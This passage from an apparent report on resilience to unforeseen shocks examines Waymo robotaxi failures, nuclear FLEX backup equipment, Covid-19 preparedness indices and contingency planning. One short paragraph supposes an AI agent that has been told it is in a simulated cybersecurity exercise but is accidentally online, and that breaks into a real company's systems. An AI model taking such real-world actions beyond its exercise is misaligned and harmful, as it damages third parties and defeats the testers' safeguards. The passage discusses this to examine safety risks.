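Wang and colleagues' definition requires an agent to diagnose the shift, choose among different responses, use something outside the model and check the result. In SAIL-ON, characterising changes did little to improve recovery, which gives some reason to doubt the value of diagnosis. But diagnosis is more useful when the possible responses differ greatly. An agent that can search, calculate or call a doctor needs to know which of these the problem requires.

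Tools also bring new ways to fail. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) describes shifts that cascade, as when an agent misreads a request, chooses the wrong tool, receives an error and bases its next step on that error. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that tools' interfaces change over time and that an agent's own actions can alter its surroundings. A crisis may also cut off the resources when the agent needs them most, just as a backup generator fails in a blackout if its fuel pump runs on mains power.

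SAIL-ON ended before agents built on language models became common, so its results offer little evidence of how well such agents would do. Hiding changes from the agents' designers would no longer be enough, because the model's pretraining data may describe a similar change. For example, a change to chess that returns captured pieces to the board resembles a rule of the Japanese game shogi. A blind test for these agents would need changes that nobody has written about, including some that affect the tools the agents use.

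## What robotaxis and AI agents did outside their tested conditions

Failures of driverless taxis, or robotaxis, are unusually well documented for machines in public use, because they happen in front of witnesses and operators must report safety defects. The leading American operator is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet.

### The San Francisco blackout

At 1:09 pm on Saturday 20 December 2025, parts of San Francisco began to lose power after a fire at a substation. Smart Cities Dive (2025) reports that the outage peaked two hours later, when about 130,000 customers had no electricity. Traffic lights went dark on major roads. Waymo's cars stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes, and vehicles backed up behind them. The company suspended its service until Sunday.

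Waymo had prepared its cars for dark traffic lights. Its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, according to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, which Waymo published three days later. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But a car sometimes sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that its choice is the safest. So many cars did this at once that a backlog formed, and some waited in the road for an answer.

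Waymo has not disclosed how many requests the cars sent or how many people were answering them, but invented numbers show how a backlog can appear suddenly. Suppose the staff can answer 600 requests an hour. They get 300 an hour on a normal day and 500 in a small outage, so cars rarely wait long. If a large outage brings 900 an hour, the queue grows by 300 every hour. With λ requests arriving per hour and μ answers per hour, a car that joins the queue t hours into the outage waits

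$$\text{wait} = \frac{(\lambda - \mu)\,t}{\mu}$$

After two hours, that is an hour. The small outage gives almost no warning of this, because the staff can still keep up. This fits Waymo's account that it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and that they had worked well in smaller outages.

People in a city can notice even a few stuck cars. If 1% of the 7,000 crossings had involved a long delay, 70 cars would have been standing at junctions. Stuck cars can also block one another, as the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed in pictures from that day (*On Waymo's Traffic Jams*). Staff may then have to free the cars in a particular order, which a system that handles each request separately will not do. Smith suggests that managing the queue poorly could lengthen delays well beyond what a staff shortage would cause.

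The weak point was therefore that many cars depended on few people. Tesla also had robotaxis in San Francisco, but each had a human driver on board, so no queue could form. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the outage did not affect them.

Under the industry's standard classification, a level 4 vehicle must be able to reach a safe state without human help. Smith also says that a car that pauses in a busy lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in level 3. Waiting for confirmation protected people at the junction from an unsafe crossing, but the stopped car obstructed other road users.

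Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicle safety, called the failure "entirely foreseeable". Smith and the law professor Matthew Wansley had already called for emergency plans that covered overwhelmed remote assistants, lost communications and roads blocked by robotaxis. The blackout resembles the Japanese tsunami in that experts had anticipated the danger. Waymo had procedures for dark traffic signals, but they suited only a few at a time.

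Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional outages, so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It also promised to improve its emergency procedures and its training for police and firefighters. The software change should reduce the number of requests in the next blackout, but it also means fewer human checks. It is a form of specified resilience, because it prepares the cars for blackouts in particular. An earthquake or a cyberattack might cause a similar surge of requests, and then the ability to get out of the way whenever an answer was slow to arrive would help more.

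### A year of recalls

Manufacturers report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator. For a robotaxi, a recall usually means new software or new limits on where it can drive. NHTSA's recall reports include *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) on school buses, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) on floods and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) on construction zones. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes two more recalls from November 2026.

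| Filed | Vehicles | Problem | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Cars waiting for a school bus drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out | New software |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | On faster roads, cars slowed down for flood water but did not stop | For now, avoid places and times with a high risk of flooding |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Cars entered freeway construction zones and drove through them at speed | New software and more remote assistance |
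| November 2026 | 4,488 | Cars entered closed freeway lanes | For now, stay off freeways |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Cars did not always stay stopped for police hand signals | New software |

The school bus problem came from a change to another part of the software. Waymo's cars already had a feature that kept them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. The feature had not caused this problem before autumn 2025, when the company deployed a new method for predicting what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a waiting car was in the bus's way, so the car drove on. The problem arose from a new combination of familiar parts inside the car.

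Waymo updated every affected car in November 2025. A year later, NHTSA began investigating whether the update had worked. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

Something similar happened in construction zones. In April 2026, Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone, put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving and wrote new software that recognises construction zones better, ranks them above other hazards and slows the car when it may be in one. It began returning to freeways on 25 June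 and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

In the autumn the cars entered closed lanes again. The November filing lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo released an update on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. Three days later, three cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones.

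Also on 6 November, a Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing all the traffic on a freeway. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November, and Waymo then restricted freeway driving elsewhere too. The department said the new incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions" (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Before its cars can return to the freeways, Waymo must show that they can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

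### Did one fix help with the next problem?

The autumn incidents show that the June software update did not solve the problem it was meant to solve, and it is hard to see any sign that it helped with other problems. It may still have reduced the risk at each construction zone, but nobody outside Waymo knows how many zones the cars handled correctly before and after the update.

The filings suggest that these failures occurred when sensible aims clashed and the software ranked them wrongly. In the school bus case, it prioritized not delaying the bus over waiting for it. In the construction zones, it could prioritize avoiding other hazards over staying out of closed lanes. Each remedy corrected the priority between the two aims that had clashed. But 20 such aims form 190 possible pairs, and a clash may matter only in unusual circumstances, so correcting one pair does not necessarily fix the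 others.

Some fixes also applied only in narrow circumstances. The June software improved a car's response to emergency vehicles when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. In November, the police vehicles were slowing traffic on an open freeway, where that improvement may not have applied.

Twelve of the 13 entries into construction zones in spring 2026 took place on two dates, so Lehman and colleagues' warning about many copies of the same agent applies here. Identical software also has a benefit, since a remedy can reach every car quickly. Waymo applied its flood restrictions to the whole fleet on the day of the incident that prompted them, which would be impossible with thousands of human drivers.

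It is hard to find one right response even to a familiar hazard like flooding. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross. It slowed down but still drove in. On 18 November, when a storm flooded parts of San Francisco, Waymo's cars were too cautious. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes a car that stopped in front of water spouting from a manhole and blocked one of the few passable lanes. A passenger elsewhere reported that their car pulled over more than ten times in an hour and a half and that they couldn't reach support, they guessed because too many people were calling.

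Stopping would have been right on the fast road in April, but on Oak Street it made the traffic worse. A person at the scene could see that the Waymo car was blocking the shallowest of the flooded lanes. Besides detecting the flood, the car would have needed to judge the water's depth and notice that it was blocking the way.

Waymo did get quicker at withdrawing its cars. During the blackout, it suspended service after the streets had jammed. It reduced its fleet before the November storm and paused service at around 11 am, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that the company stopped offering rides from 23 November because storms were forecast.

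This is the clearest sign of learning that carried over from one kind of crisis to another. Taking robotaxis off the road, like having a backup generator, can help with many kinds of hazard. But forecasts do not cover substation fires, so cars may already be on the road when one starts and have to get off it. Withdrawing the cars also does more harm as more people depend on them, particularly if people need them to leave a dangerous area.

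### Fewer crashes, but still poor in a crisis?

Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure Rivers repeats alongside the recalls. The cars can have a low crash rate and still fail in unusual conditions, because the rate is an average over all driving and unusual conditions make up very little of it.

Suppose human drivers have a crash rate of 1 in all conditions, and that 1% of driving takes place in conditions the software was not prepared for. If the robotaxis have twice the human rate there, and a is their rate in the other 99%, a total of 0.05 requires

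$$0.99\,a + 0.01 \times 2 = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad a \approx 0.03$$

To use invented numbers, a fleet could crash 95% less often than human drivers overall and still be twice as dangerous as they are in rare conditions. Real robotaxis may well be safer than people in a crisis too, but we can't tell from the overall crash rate.

A crash rate also leaves out other kinds of harm, such as a car blocking a junction for an hour. It would not count the freeway lane closures either, since Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in them. When Waymo pauses its service for a storm, its cars drive no miles, but people keep driving. Comparing its crash rate with that of human drivers is therefore fair only if the comparison excludes human crashes during those pauses, or treats pausing as part of what makes the fleet safe.

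Human drivers are not a perfect standard either. On the morning of the November floods, San Francisco's firefighters rescued two people stuck in their cars. A large reduction in serious crashes probably matters more than anything in the recalls to someone choosing how to travel on an ordinary day, but the blackout is more informative for someone planning a city's response to an earthquake.

### Simulating events that have never happened

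In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, which generates simulated scenes for its driving software. Waymo's cars had by then driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver, but hazards such as tornadoes are too rare for the company to rely on road driving to encounter them all.

Earlier driving simulators were mostly trained on recordings of driving. The World Model builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system that was trained on a huge and varied collection of videos and can generate 3D environments that respond to a user's actions. Waymo trained Genie 3 further to produce the data its cars' sensors would record, including camera images and readings from lidar, which measures distances with laser light.

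Engineers can control a simulation in several ways:

- They can change what the car does in a recorded journey, for instance to see whether it could safely have driven on instead of giving way.
- They can rearrange the road, the traffic signals and the other road users.
- They can describe a scene in words, such as a different time of day or a snowstorm.

The system can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded. Published examples include an elephant in the road, a vehicle driving the wrong way and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture.

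The test environment, like the software under test, relies on broad pretraining. An engineer who asks for a flood need not specify how furniture floats, because the model has learned something about that from its videos, and so it fills in details the engineer would not have thought of. Someone still has to ask for the flood, although a program could generate requests at random.

The announcement doesn't report how much this helps. An obvious way to measure it would be to train one version of the driving software with the generated scenes and another without them, then compare the two on real hazards that neither had encountered. Results from other fields make a benefit plausible. Son and colleagues improved an image model with artificially generated styles, and robots trained in many varied simulators usually cope better with the kinds of changes those simulators include.

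Two months after Waymo published its simulated flood, a real Waymo car detected flood water and drove into it. This is not strong evidence against the simulator, because Waymo has not disclosed whether it had trained the software on flooded high-speed roads by then. But the car failed after detecting the water, so simulating how a flood looks may be easier than simulating what it does to a car. To learn the right response from a simulation, the software would need realistic consequences, such as the car losing its grip at the correct depth. A generated scene can look convincing and still get these consequences wrong, especially for an event that few people have filmed.

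More importantly, the announcement describes what a vehicle's sensors would record but does not mention remote assistance. If engineers had simulated one car at a dark junction before the blackout, it would probably have performed well, as most of the real ones did. To find the backlog of requests for assistance, they would have had to simulate hundreds of cars, the staff answering them, the mobile phone network and the police directing traffic by hand. None of this needs realistic images. A simple model of a queue could have shown that delays rise steeply once requests arrive faster than staff can answer them.

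Wansley and a coauthor proposed something closer to this two months before the blackout. They wanted regulators to make robotaxi companies take part in simulated emergencies, so that officials could check how each would respond. Such an exercise involves the people as well as the cars. Its organisers would still have to choose the emergencies, but they could overload the remote staff without guessing what would cause a real overload.

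### Driving in another country

In January 2025, Lehman and colleagues called it "exceedingly ambitious" to expect a driving system trained only in the United States to work in Britain without further training. British drivers keep to the left, and many signs, road markings and junctions are different.

Waymo's own expansion has not tested this directly. In October 2025 it announced plans to carry passengers in London, and it began there with trained specialists at the wheel. Even within the United States, where it operates in 15 cities, the company uses closed courses and phased tests on public roads as it expands. This caution is consistent with Lehman and colleagues' doubt, but it does not show how badly the system would have driven in London without this preparation, which would be unsafe to test on public roads.

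Wayve, a British company, trained its software mainly on British roads before it began testing in the San Francisco area in 2024. Wayve has reported that about 500 hours of American driving data, gathered over eight weeks, were enough to bring the software's performance there up to its British level. The company measured this itself, during supervised driving, and the result provides little evidence of how the software would handle rare emergencies.

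Lehman and colleagues therefore seem to have been right that a system needs some local experience, but it may not need much. Most of what a driver has to know, such as how pedestrians move and how long a car takes to stop, is the same in both countries, so the move is a new combination of mostly familiar parts. Adapting to it goes well when the company can collect local data before it depends on the result, but a blackout allows no time for that.

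### AI agents that wrongly believe they are in a simulation

Agents made from language models can also meet conditions their testers didn't intend. Suppose testers give an agent a cybersecurity exercise and tell it that it is in a simulation, but a configuration error has connected it to the internet. The agent might then break into a real company's systems while trying to complete the exercise. Isolation from the internet and the agent's own caution are both supposed to prevent real harm, but here the caution would depend on the isolation, much as the Japanese generators depended on the sea walls. Because the testers rely on the isolation, they tell the agent something that makes caution seem unnecessary, and this becomes false when the isolation fails. The agent may still receive signs that its surroundings are real, as Yamin and colleagues' theorem requires, but those signs help only if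 the agent gives them more weight than the testers' description.

### The limits of incident reports

An incident report can show that a failure is possible. For example, a report of one car driving in a closed lane refutes the claim that its software always avoids closed lanes. Such reports are much less useful for estimating how often a system fails or judging whether another design would have done better.

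The main gap in the public records is the number of successes. Thirteen entries into construction zones would be alarming if the cars had encountered 100 such zones and much less so if they had encountered 100,000, but the filings don't include the total. When a car handles an unfamiliar hazard smoothly, there is usually no filing or video, so public records overstate the share of surprises that end badly. They can also miss failures that nobody noticed.

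The manufacturer writes the recall filing, including the explanation of what went wrong. Waymo has much better data than any outsider, but it also has an interest in how the incident looks. Smith argues that Waymo should disclose more about its failures, including what it does not yet know and when it has carried out each remedy. The explanation can also change as the company learns more. NHTSA received a first version of the construction zone filing on 17 June, in which Waymo promised only general improvements, and a fuller version on 2 July.

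Counting news reports is worse. The Machine Record lists ten entries in its timeline for the flood pause of 18 November, but six link to the same article. Dramatic incidents in a city full of phones and journalists also get more attention than similar ones elsewhere.

Even perfect records would be hard to compare, because the system keeps changing. The cars that entered closed lanes in November ran different software from those that did so in May, belonged to a larger fleet and may have driven on different roads. Incidents could rise because an update failed, because the cars drove more, or because there was more roadwork. No one can rerun the blackout with twice as many remote workers, or with cars that pull over if no one answers within a minute.

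## Nuclear plants and health systems after shocks outside their plans

Waymo's cars meet small surprises every day, but a nuclear plant or a national health system may go decades without a large one. The people who run plants and health systems can't wait for failures to show them what to fix, so they need some idea beforehand of what would help in any kind of crisis.

### Nine conditions for general resilience

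Carpenter and colleagues list nine conditions that favour general resilience. They write about communities and the ecosystems they depend on, but most of the conditions could apply to a hospital or a power company.

| Condition | How it should help | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity | Parts that do the same job react differently to a shock, so some keep working | A disease kills one grass species, and others still hold the soil |
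| Modularity | Barriers stop damage from spreading | Firebreaks and quarantine |
| Openness | Help and replacements can come from outside | Seeds blow in from unburnt land |
| Reserves | Survivors and stored knowledge allow rebuilding | People remember how they coped with an earlier disaster |
| Feedbacks | People soon feel the results of their actions | Penalties fall quickly on those who overfish |
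| Nestedness | Each problem goes to a level of government of the right size | A county handles a local flood, and a national government handles a drought |
| Monitoring | People notice trouble early | Regular measurements of a lake |
| Leadership | A few people connect groups and get them to act | An official brings rival agencies together |
| Trust | People keep agreements when cheating would pay | Neighbours who have often dealt with each other share water |

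Managing feedbacks can also mean keeping a system away from dangerous thresholds. When the soil around a lake contains less phosphorus, the lake is further from the point where toxic algae take over, so an unexpected disturbance is less likely to push it past that point.

Modularity and openness conflict. Imagine ten towns that each have a 10% chance of a bad harvest in any year, independently of one another. If they trade, the towns with food can usually feed the others. But suppose a crop disease has a 1% chance of arising in each town every year, and that trade carries it to all ten. The chance that the disease destroys a given town's harvest rises from 1% to

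$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 9.6\%$$

Trade has nearly removed one danger but created another of about the same size. In a year of disease, no town has food to spare. Carpenter and colleagues describe the best balance between the two dangers as an open research question for societies, although ecologists understand it for some ecosystems.

The evidence for the list as a whole is thin. Carpenter and colleagues drew it from earlier research and acknowledge that only a few case studies show whether such strategies work in the long run. They don't know whether some conditions matter more than others. Testing preparations without hindsight requires a record of them from before the shock. Such records exist for both nuclear power and pandemics. American nuclear plants bought all-purpose emergency equipment years before they needed it, and researchers scored nearly every country's health security just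 before Covid-19.

### Pumps and generators for any cause

Designers of nuclear plants traditionally start from a list of "design-basis accidents", such as a burst cooling pipe, and show that the plant's installed equipment can cope with each one. The tsunami that overtopped Japan's sea walls in 2011 was larger than the one Fukushima Daiichi was designed for, and the plant's reactors lost the power they needed for cooling. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, so it can melt if cooling stops.

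In 2012 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered plants to prepare for natural disasters worse than those they had planned for. The NRC (2014) describes three phases, in which staff first use installed equipment, then portable equipment kept at the plant, and finally equipment from elsewhere that can keep the reactor cool indefinitely. The industry's programme for this is called FLEX.

In slides for the regulator, the nuclear executive Pete Sena (2014) defined the problem as removing heat during a long loss of power, "regardless of initiating event". FLEX mainly protects against one effect, the loss of power and cooling, from almost any cause. Entergy, the owner of the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts, wrote that its FLEX strategy was largely independent of systems that "even the most unforeseen" external events might affect. That is true only if the event does not harm the portable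 equipment, its connection points at the plant, or the staff.

France set up a rapid-response force, FARN, within its national power company, EDF. Its crews train at four bases and can bring pumps, generators and compressed air to any French nuclear plant within 24 hours, so they can help with many kinds of damage. France also required each reactor to have an additional protected diesel generator, which can run before any crew arrives.

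American safety measures after Fukushima cost more than $4 billion, according to *Upgrades to Backup Safety Systems Part of Fukushima Response*, a page from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade group. That is about $60 million for each of the 65 plants that Utility Dive counted. Plants had begun buying some of the equipment earlier, to comply with rules that followed the terrorist attacks of September 2001 (Claims Journal, 2012), so equipment meant for an attack also became part of their preparation for a flood.

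Two national centres, in Memphis and Phoenix, store extra pumps and generators for any plant that needs them. They went on standby for Hurricane Florence in 2018, as World Nuclear News reported in *US resilience in face of the storm*. Standby tests whether staff respond when called, but not whether lorries can deliver the equipment through a flooded region.

### The storm at Duane Arnold

The most informative event so far was a derecho, a long line of violent thunderstorms, that struck the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa on 10 August 2020. The NRC analysed it in *Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho* (2021). Winds of more than 100 mph damaged all six of the plant's outside power sources. The reactor shut down, and two installed diesel generators ran the safety equipment for about 25 hours.

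The storm also threatened the generators. Debris clogged a strainer in the water system that cooled one of them, and operators had to bypass the strainer. The wind also damaged the building that held the FLEX equipment, but the equipment still worked, as Matthew Leech of the NRC reported in *Duane Arnold Derecho* (2022).

Nobody used that equipment. Staff discussed moving it into position once the storm had passed, but decided not to, so its benefit is an estimate. NRC analysts estimated that, given what had happened, the chance of core damage was 8 × 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 1,250, and that without FLEX it would have been about ten times as high, or 1 in 125. The storm was one of only two American events between 2015 and 2024 in the NRC's second most serious class of near-accidents, according to Inside Climate News in *Google Data Centers Will Bring Nuclear Power Back To Tornado Country*.

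The tenfold difference depends on how often portable equipment works. Early data suggested that portable generators fail to start 3 to 10 times as often as installed ones, and portable pumps at least 8 times as often. For their best estimate, the analysts assumed that portable equipment fails only three times as often as installed equipment. They also dropped an assumption that the core would be damaged if normal power did not return within 72 hours. Both choices make FLEX look better, and the analysts named both as important uncertainties.

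The test records are not much help. In an audit of the industry's data, the NRC found no explicit definition of a failure and questioned some tests the industry had counted as successful starts. Staff rarely run the equipment for more than an hour in a test, but a real outage can last days. Three years before the storm, the NRC's *Inspection Report 05000331/2017009* (2017) had found no significant problems with Duane Arnold's arrangements. An inspection like this checks that a plant has done what the rules require, which is easier than checking that the equipment would run for three days.

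### What portable equipment cannot fix

FLEX works only if there is time to set up its portable equipment. If one of Duane Arnold's pressure-relief valves had stuck open during a total loss of power, core damage would have taken four to six hours, long enough to connect a portable pump. But about 35% of the remaining risk came from a faster sequence, in which both diesel generators and both main emergency cooling systems fail and operators can't restore power within 30 minutes. Protection against that sequence depends on the plant's installed equipment.

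A plan can also overestimate how much time operators have. The FLEX plan for the River Bend plant in Louisiana assumed that the control room would take nearly a day to become too hot without cooling, but it actually heated up in about half an hour, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Safety inFLEXibility*. Working pumps may be useless if the heat forces the people directing them to leave.

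Leech and other NRC staff then examined eight plants under conditions like those at Duane Arnold. FLEX brought "a significant safety benefit", but so did extra diesel generators that did not depend on the same cooling water. An invented example shows why that independence matters. Suppose each generator has a 5% chance of breaking down by itself, and there is a 1% chance that debris stops every water-cooled generator at once:

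| Generators | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|
| Two water-cooled | 1.25% |
| Three water-cooled | 1.01% |
| Two water-cooled and one air-cooled | 0.06% |

A third generator of the same kind hardly helps, because debris would stop it too. An air-cooled one cuts the risk to a twentieth. Carpenter and colleagues recommend this kind of diversity, which doesn't require anyone to predict what will clog the water system.

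By the most demanding standard, Duane Arnold was not robust. The storm destroyed its cooling towers, and the owner, who had already planned to close the plant within months, did not restart it. But no accident followed, and nuclear safety is mainly meant to keep failures tolerable in this way.

### Did better-prepared countries have fewer Covid-19 deaths?

The Global Health Security Index came out in October 2019, just before Covid-19. It scores 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, their health systems, their international commitments and their "risk environment", which includes government effectiveness, inequality and infrastructure. Most of this is general capacity that would help against many diseases.

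The index did poorly in the first comparisons. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found that countries with higher scores tended to have more reported COVID-19 deaths per person by July 2020, with a correlation of 0.31. The United States had the highest score and was doing badly.

Timing explains some of this. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that in the larger European Union countries and the United Kingdom, the correlation between scores and death rates was 0.52 early in the pandemic, had disappeared by the end of 2020, and was −0.55 by July 2021. A study that stopped after the first wave would have linked higher scores to higher death rates, while one that ran for a year longer would have linked them to lower death rates.

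Better-prepared countries also count deaths better and tend to have older populations, which are more vulnerable to Covid-19. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, corrected for both in 183 countries. They used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times, and divided them by the deaths each country would have had with American death rates at every age:

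$$\text{mortality ratio} = \frac{\text{excess deaths}}{\sum_i u_i\,p_i}$$

Here u_i is the American Covid-19 death rate in age group i, and p_i is the number of people of that age in the country. A ratio of 2 means the country had twice as many deaths as it would have had at American rates.

The correlation between the index and excess deaths was slightly positive (0.11) before the correction for age and negative (−0.39) after it. Among countries with similar incomes, an index score 5 points higher was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower. The world average ratio was 1.79.

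The apparent benefit of preparation depends on which estimates of excess deaths are used. The main analysis used those from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre in Seattle. With estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, the relationship disappeared, and only the risk environment was still associated with fewer deaths. Jessica Bell and Jennifer Nuzzo co-wrote both the study and the 2021 edition of the index, so they had some stake in the result.

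Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, reached a different conclusion with data from the same institute. They studied infections in 177 countries separately from the share of infected people who died, and adjusted for more background factors, including altitude, smoking and body weight. None of the preparedness indices had a meaningful relationship with either outcome, but higher trust was associated with fewer infections. If this relationship were causal, raising people's trust in one another to at least Denmark's level everywhere would have prevented about 40% of infections, and doing the same for trust in government would have prevented 13%.

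This agrees with the last item on Carpenter and colleagues' list. Vaccination is a plausible mechanism, since higher trust also went with higher vaccination rates in richer countries. But trust may partly be a proxy for something else, such as a long history of competent government.

### Is the index just measuring wealth?

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, divided 59 countries into advanced and emerging economies. Across all 59, countries with higher index scores tended to have lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. Within each group, the relationship was mostly too weak to distinguish from chance. Advanced economies had higher scores and fewer excess deaths, so the index could seem to predict deaths even if it only identified rich countries.

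Splitting the countries also makes each group smaller, so a real effect is harder to detect. And wealth could improve outcomes partly by paying for preparation, such as laboratories. In that case, comparing only countries of similar wealth would hide some of the benefit of preparation.

Another approach is to follow the same countries over time. Headley, Kim and Tozan (2025), in *Countries’ progress towards Global Health Security (GHS) increased health systems resilience*, looked at whether health systems kept up routine childhood vaccination during the pandemic. This measures whether ordinary services continued, and it avoids the problem of uncounted Covid-19 deaths. Average coverage changed as follows:

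| Countries | 2015–2019 | 2020–2022 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 with a score of at least 57 | 92.9% | 92.5% | −0.4 |
| 169 with a lower score | 86.3% | 83.0% | −3.3 |

Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the changes in coverage in the two groups. It assumes that coverage would have changed by the same amount in both if they had been equally prepared. Before adjustment, the changes differed by 2.9 points. After adjusting for income and region, Headley and colleagues estimated that high preparedness prevented a fall of 0.91 points a year, so most of the 2.9-point gap probably had other causes.

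Even the smaller figure is uncertain. The high-scoring group contained no low-income or lower-middle-income countries, while the other group had 77. Headley and colleagues also tried cut-off scores from 0 to 100 and chose the lowest at which a protective effect appeared, which raises the chance of finding one by luck.

A control group of countries with the same wealth, age structure, geography and public trust, but less preparation, would settle some of this. No such group exists, and statistical adjustment can account only for measured differences. Countries also chose their own preparations, often because of earlier outbreaks that had taught the public to be careful. An index measures what a country could do, not what its leaders did. Among the 57 high-income countries that Ledesma and colleagues studied, the United States had the 41st-lowest mortality ratio, which they blame on conflicting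 state policies, slow approval of tests and mixed messages.

All 183 countries faced the same virus, so together they provide only one test of how health systems handle unforeseen shocks, and adding more countries would not change that. A country that did well against Covid-19 might do badly against a disease that spreads through water or mainly kills children.

The conflict between modularity and openness also appears in these data. Iceland, Australia and New Zealand, islands that could control their borders, had some of the lowest mortality ratios. But Ledesma and colleagues found lower ratios in countries with cross-border health agreements too, and point to European hospitals that accepted patients from overwhelmed neighbours. Keeping a border open to nurses and patients but closed to most other travellers might combine modularity and openness, but it would place a heavy burden on everyone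 else.

### A named disease, a virus family or anything at all

Before 2020, the United Kingdom's main pandemic plan was for influenza. A public inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Stockpiled flu drugs do nothing against a coronavirus, though masks and intensive care beds help against both diseases.

A **vaccine platform**, a method for making many vaccines by changing one component, falls between a plan for one disease and general capacity. In an mRNA vaccine, that component is a strand of genetic instructions from which the body makes a harmless piece of the virus. A new vaccine needs new instructions, but the factory and most of the process stay the same. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and the first volunteer received Moderna's vaccine about nine weeks later, on 16 March.

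That speed depended on knowing which piece of the virus to use and what shape it should have, as well as on the platform. Researchers had already worked this out for related coronaviruses, including the one that causes MERS, a disease first identified in 2012. Many scientists therefore propose studying at least one representative virus from each of the two dozen or so families that infect people, so that much of the design work is done before a relative causes an outbreak. In 2024 the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases set up a research network to do this.

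Studying one virus per family prepares for an unknown member of a known family. How well this works depends on how closely the relatives resemble one another, which nobody can be sure of beforehand. For a virus from an unfamiliar family, the factory would still be useful, but vaccine designers would have to find the right target during the crisis, which can take decades. Scientists had HIV's complete genome in 1985 but still had no effective vaccine forty years later.

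Both approaches also depend on governments funding them between outbreaks. In August 2025 the US health department announced that it would wind down 22 mRNA projects worth nearly $500 million, saying that the vaccines did not protect well enough against upper respiratory infections. Many vaccine researchers objected that no other method could be adapted as quickly. In December 2025 the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund, agreed to support a late-stage trial of Moderna's mRNA vaccine against H5 bird flu, from which the US government had withdrawn. By the start of 2026, mRNA technology had more scientific evidence behind it than in 2020, but much less secure public funding in the United States, which had done the most to develop it.

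### Are detailed plans useful?

In *Controversial issues in crisis management*, Capano and Toth (2024) set out both sides of a long argument about whether contingency plans are worth writing if crises rarely follow them. They define contingency plans as detailed instructions that people must follow closely in an emergency.

The sociologist E. L. Quarantelli included such planning among the general principles of disaster preparedness in 1985, and most researchers agree that organisations should have a written plan. Some want plans to be as detailed as possible, to avoid ambiguity. Critics reply that plans rest on optimistic assumptions, can't cover events nobody foresaw, and often require skills that the people on the spot don't have. The sociologist Lee Clarke called many plans "fantasy documents", a term that would also fit River Bend's assumption about its control room.

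However, Quarantelli wrote in 1988 that organisations should loosen their command structure in a disaster. Wanting a written plan is consistent with wanting staff to depart from it.

Capano and Toth take roughly this position. In their view, an organisation has to notice that something is wrong, try its prepared procedures while checking whether they work, and replace them if they don't. They recommend training people to improvise, and giving local units freedom to act while a central body spreads whatever works. Their recommendations also include diversity and modularity, which are both on Carpenter and colleagues' list.

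One example is Lombardy, the Italian region that Covid-19 hit hardest. Its health services coped less well than those of other regions, but its local social services kept working, which the researchers attribute to existing arrangements for coordination between towns. Comparing services within one region is useful because it holds constant factors such as the regional government and the timing of the outbreak. But social services and hospitals faced very different pressures, and the researchers chose the example after they knew the outcome.

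The national data only weakly support planning. In Ledesma and colleagues' study, countries with higher scores for emergency planning had slightly lower mortality ratios, but the difference was barely distinguishable from zero. Scores for practising those plans had no clear relationship with mortality ratios.

The response at Duane Arnold suggests that detailed instructions are more useful for individual tasks than for whole emergencies. When forecasters issued a severe weather watch, staff began hourly checks of the generators and stopped moving fuel. Later they bypassed the clogged strainer. Instructions for bypassing a strainer are useful whatever has clogged it, so they can be detailed without predicting the cause. A script for an entire storm would be much less useful, because its writers would have to predict which parts would fail and in what order.

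### How much should general protection cost?

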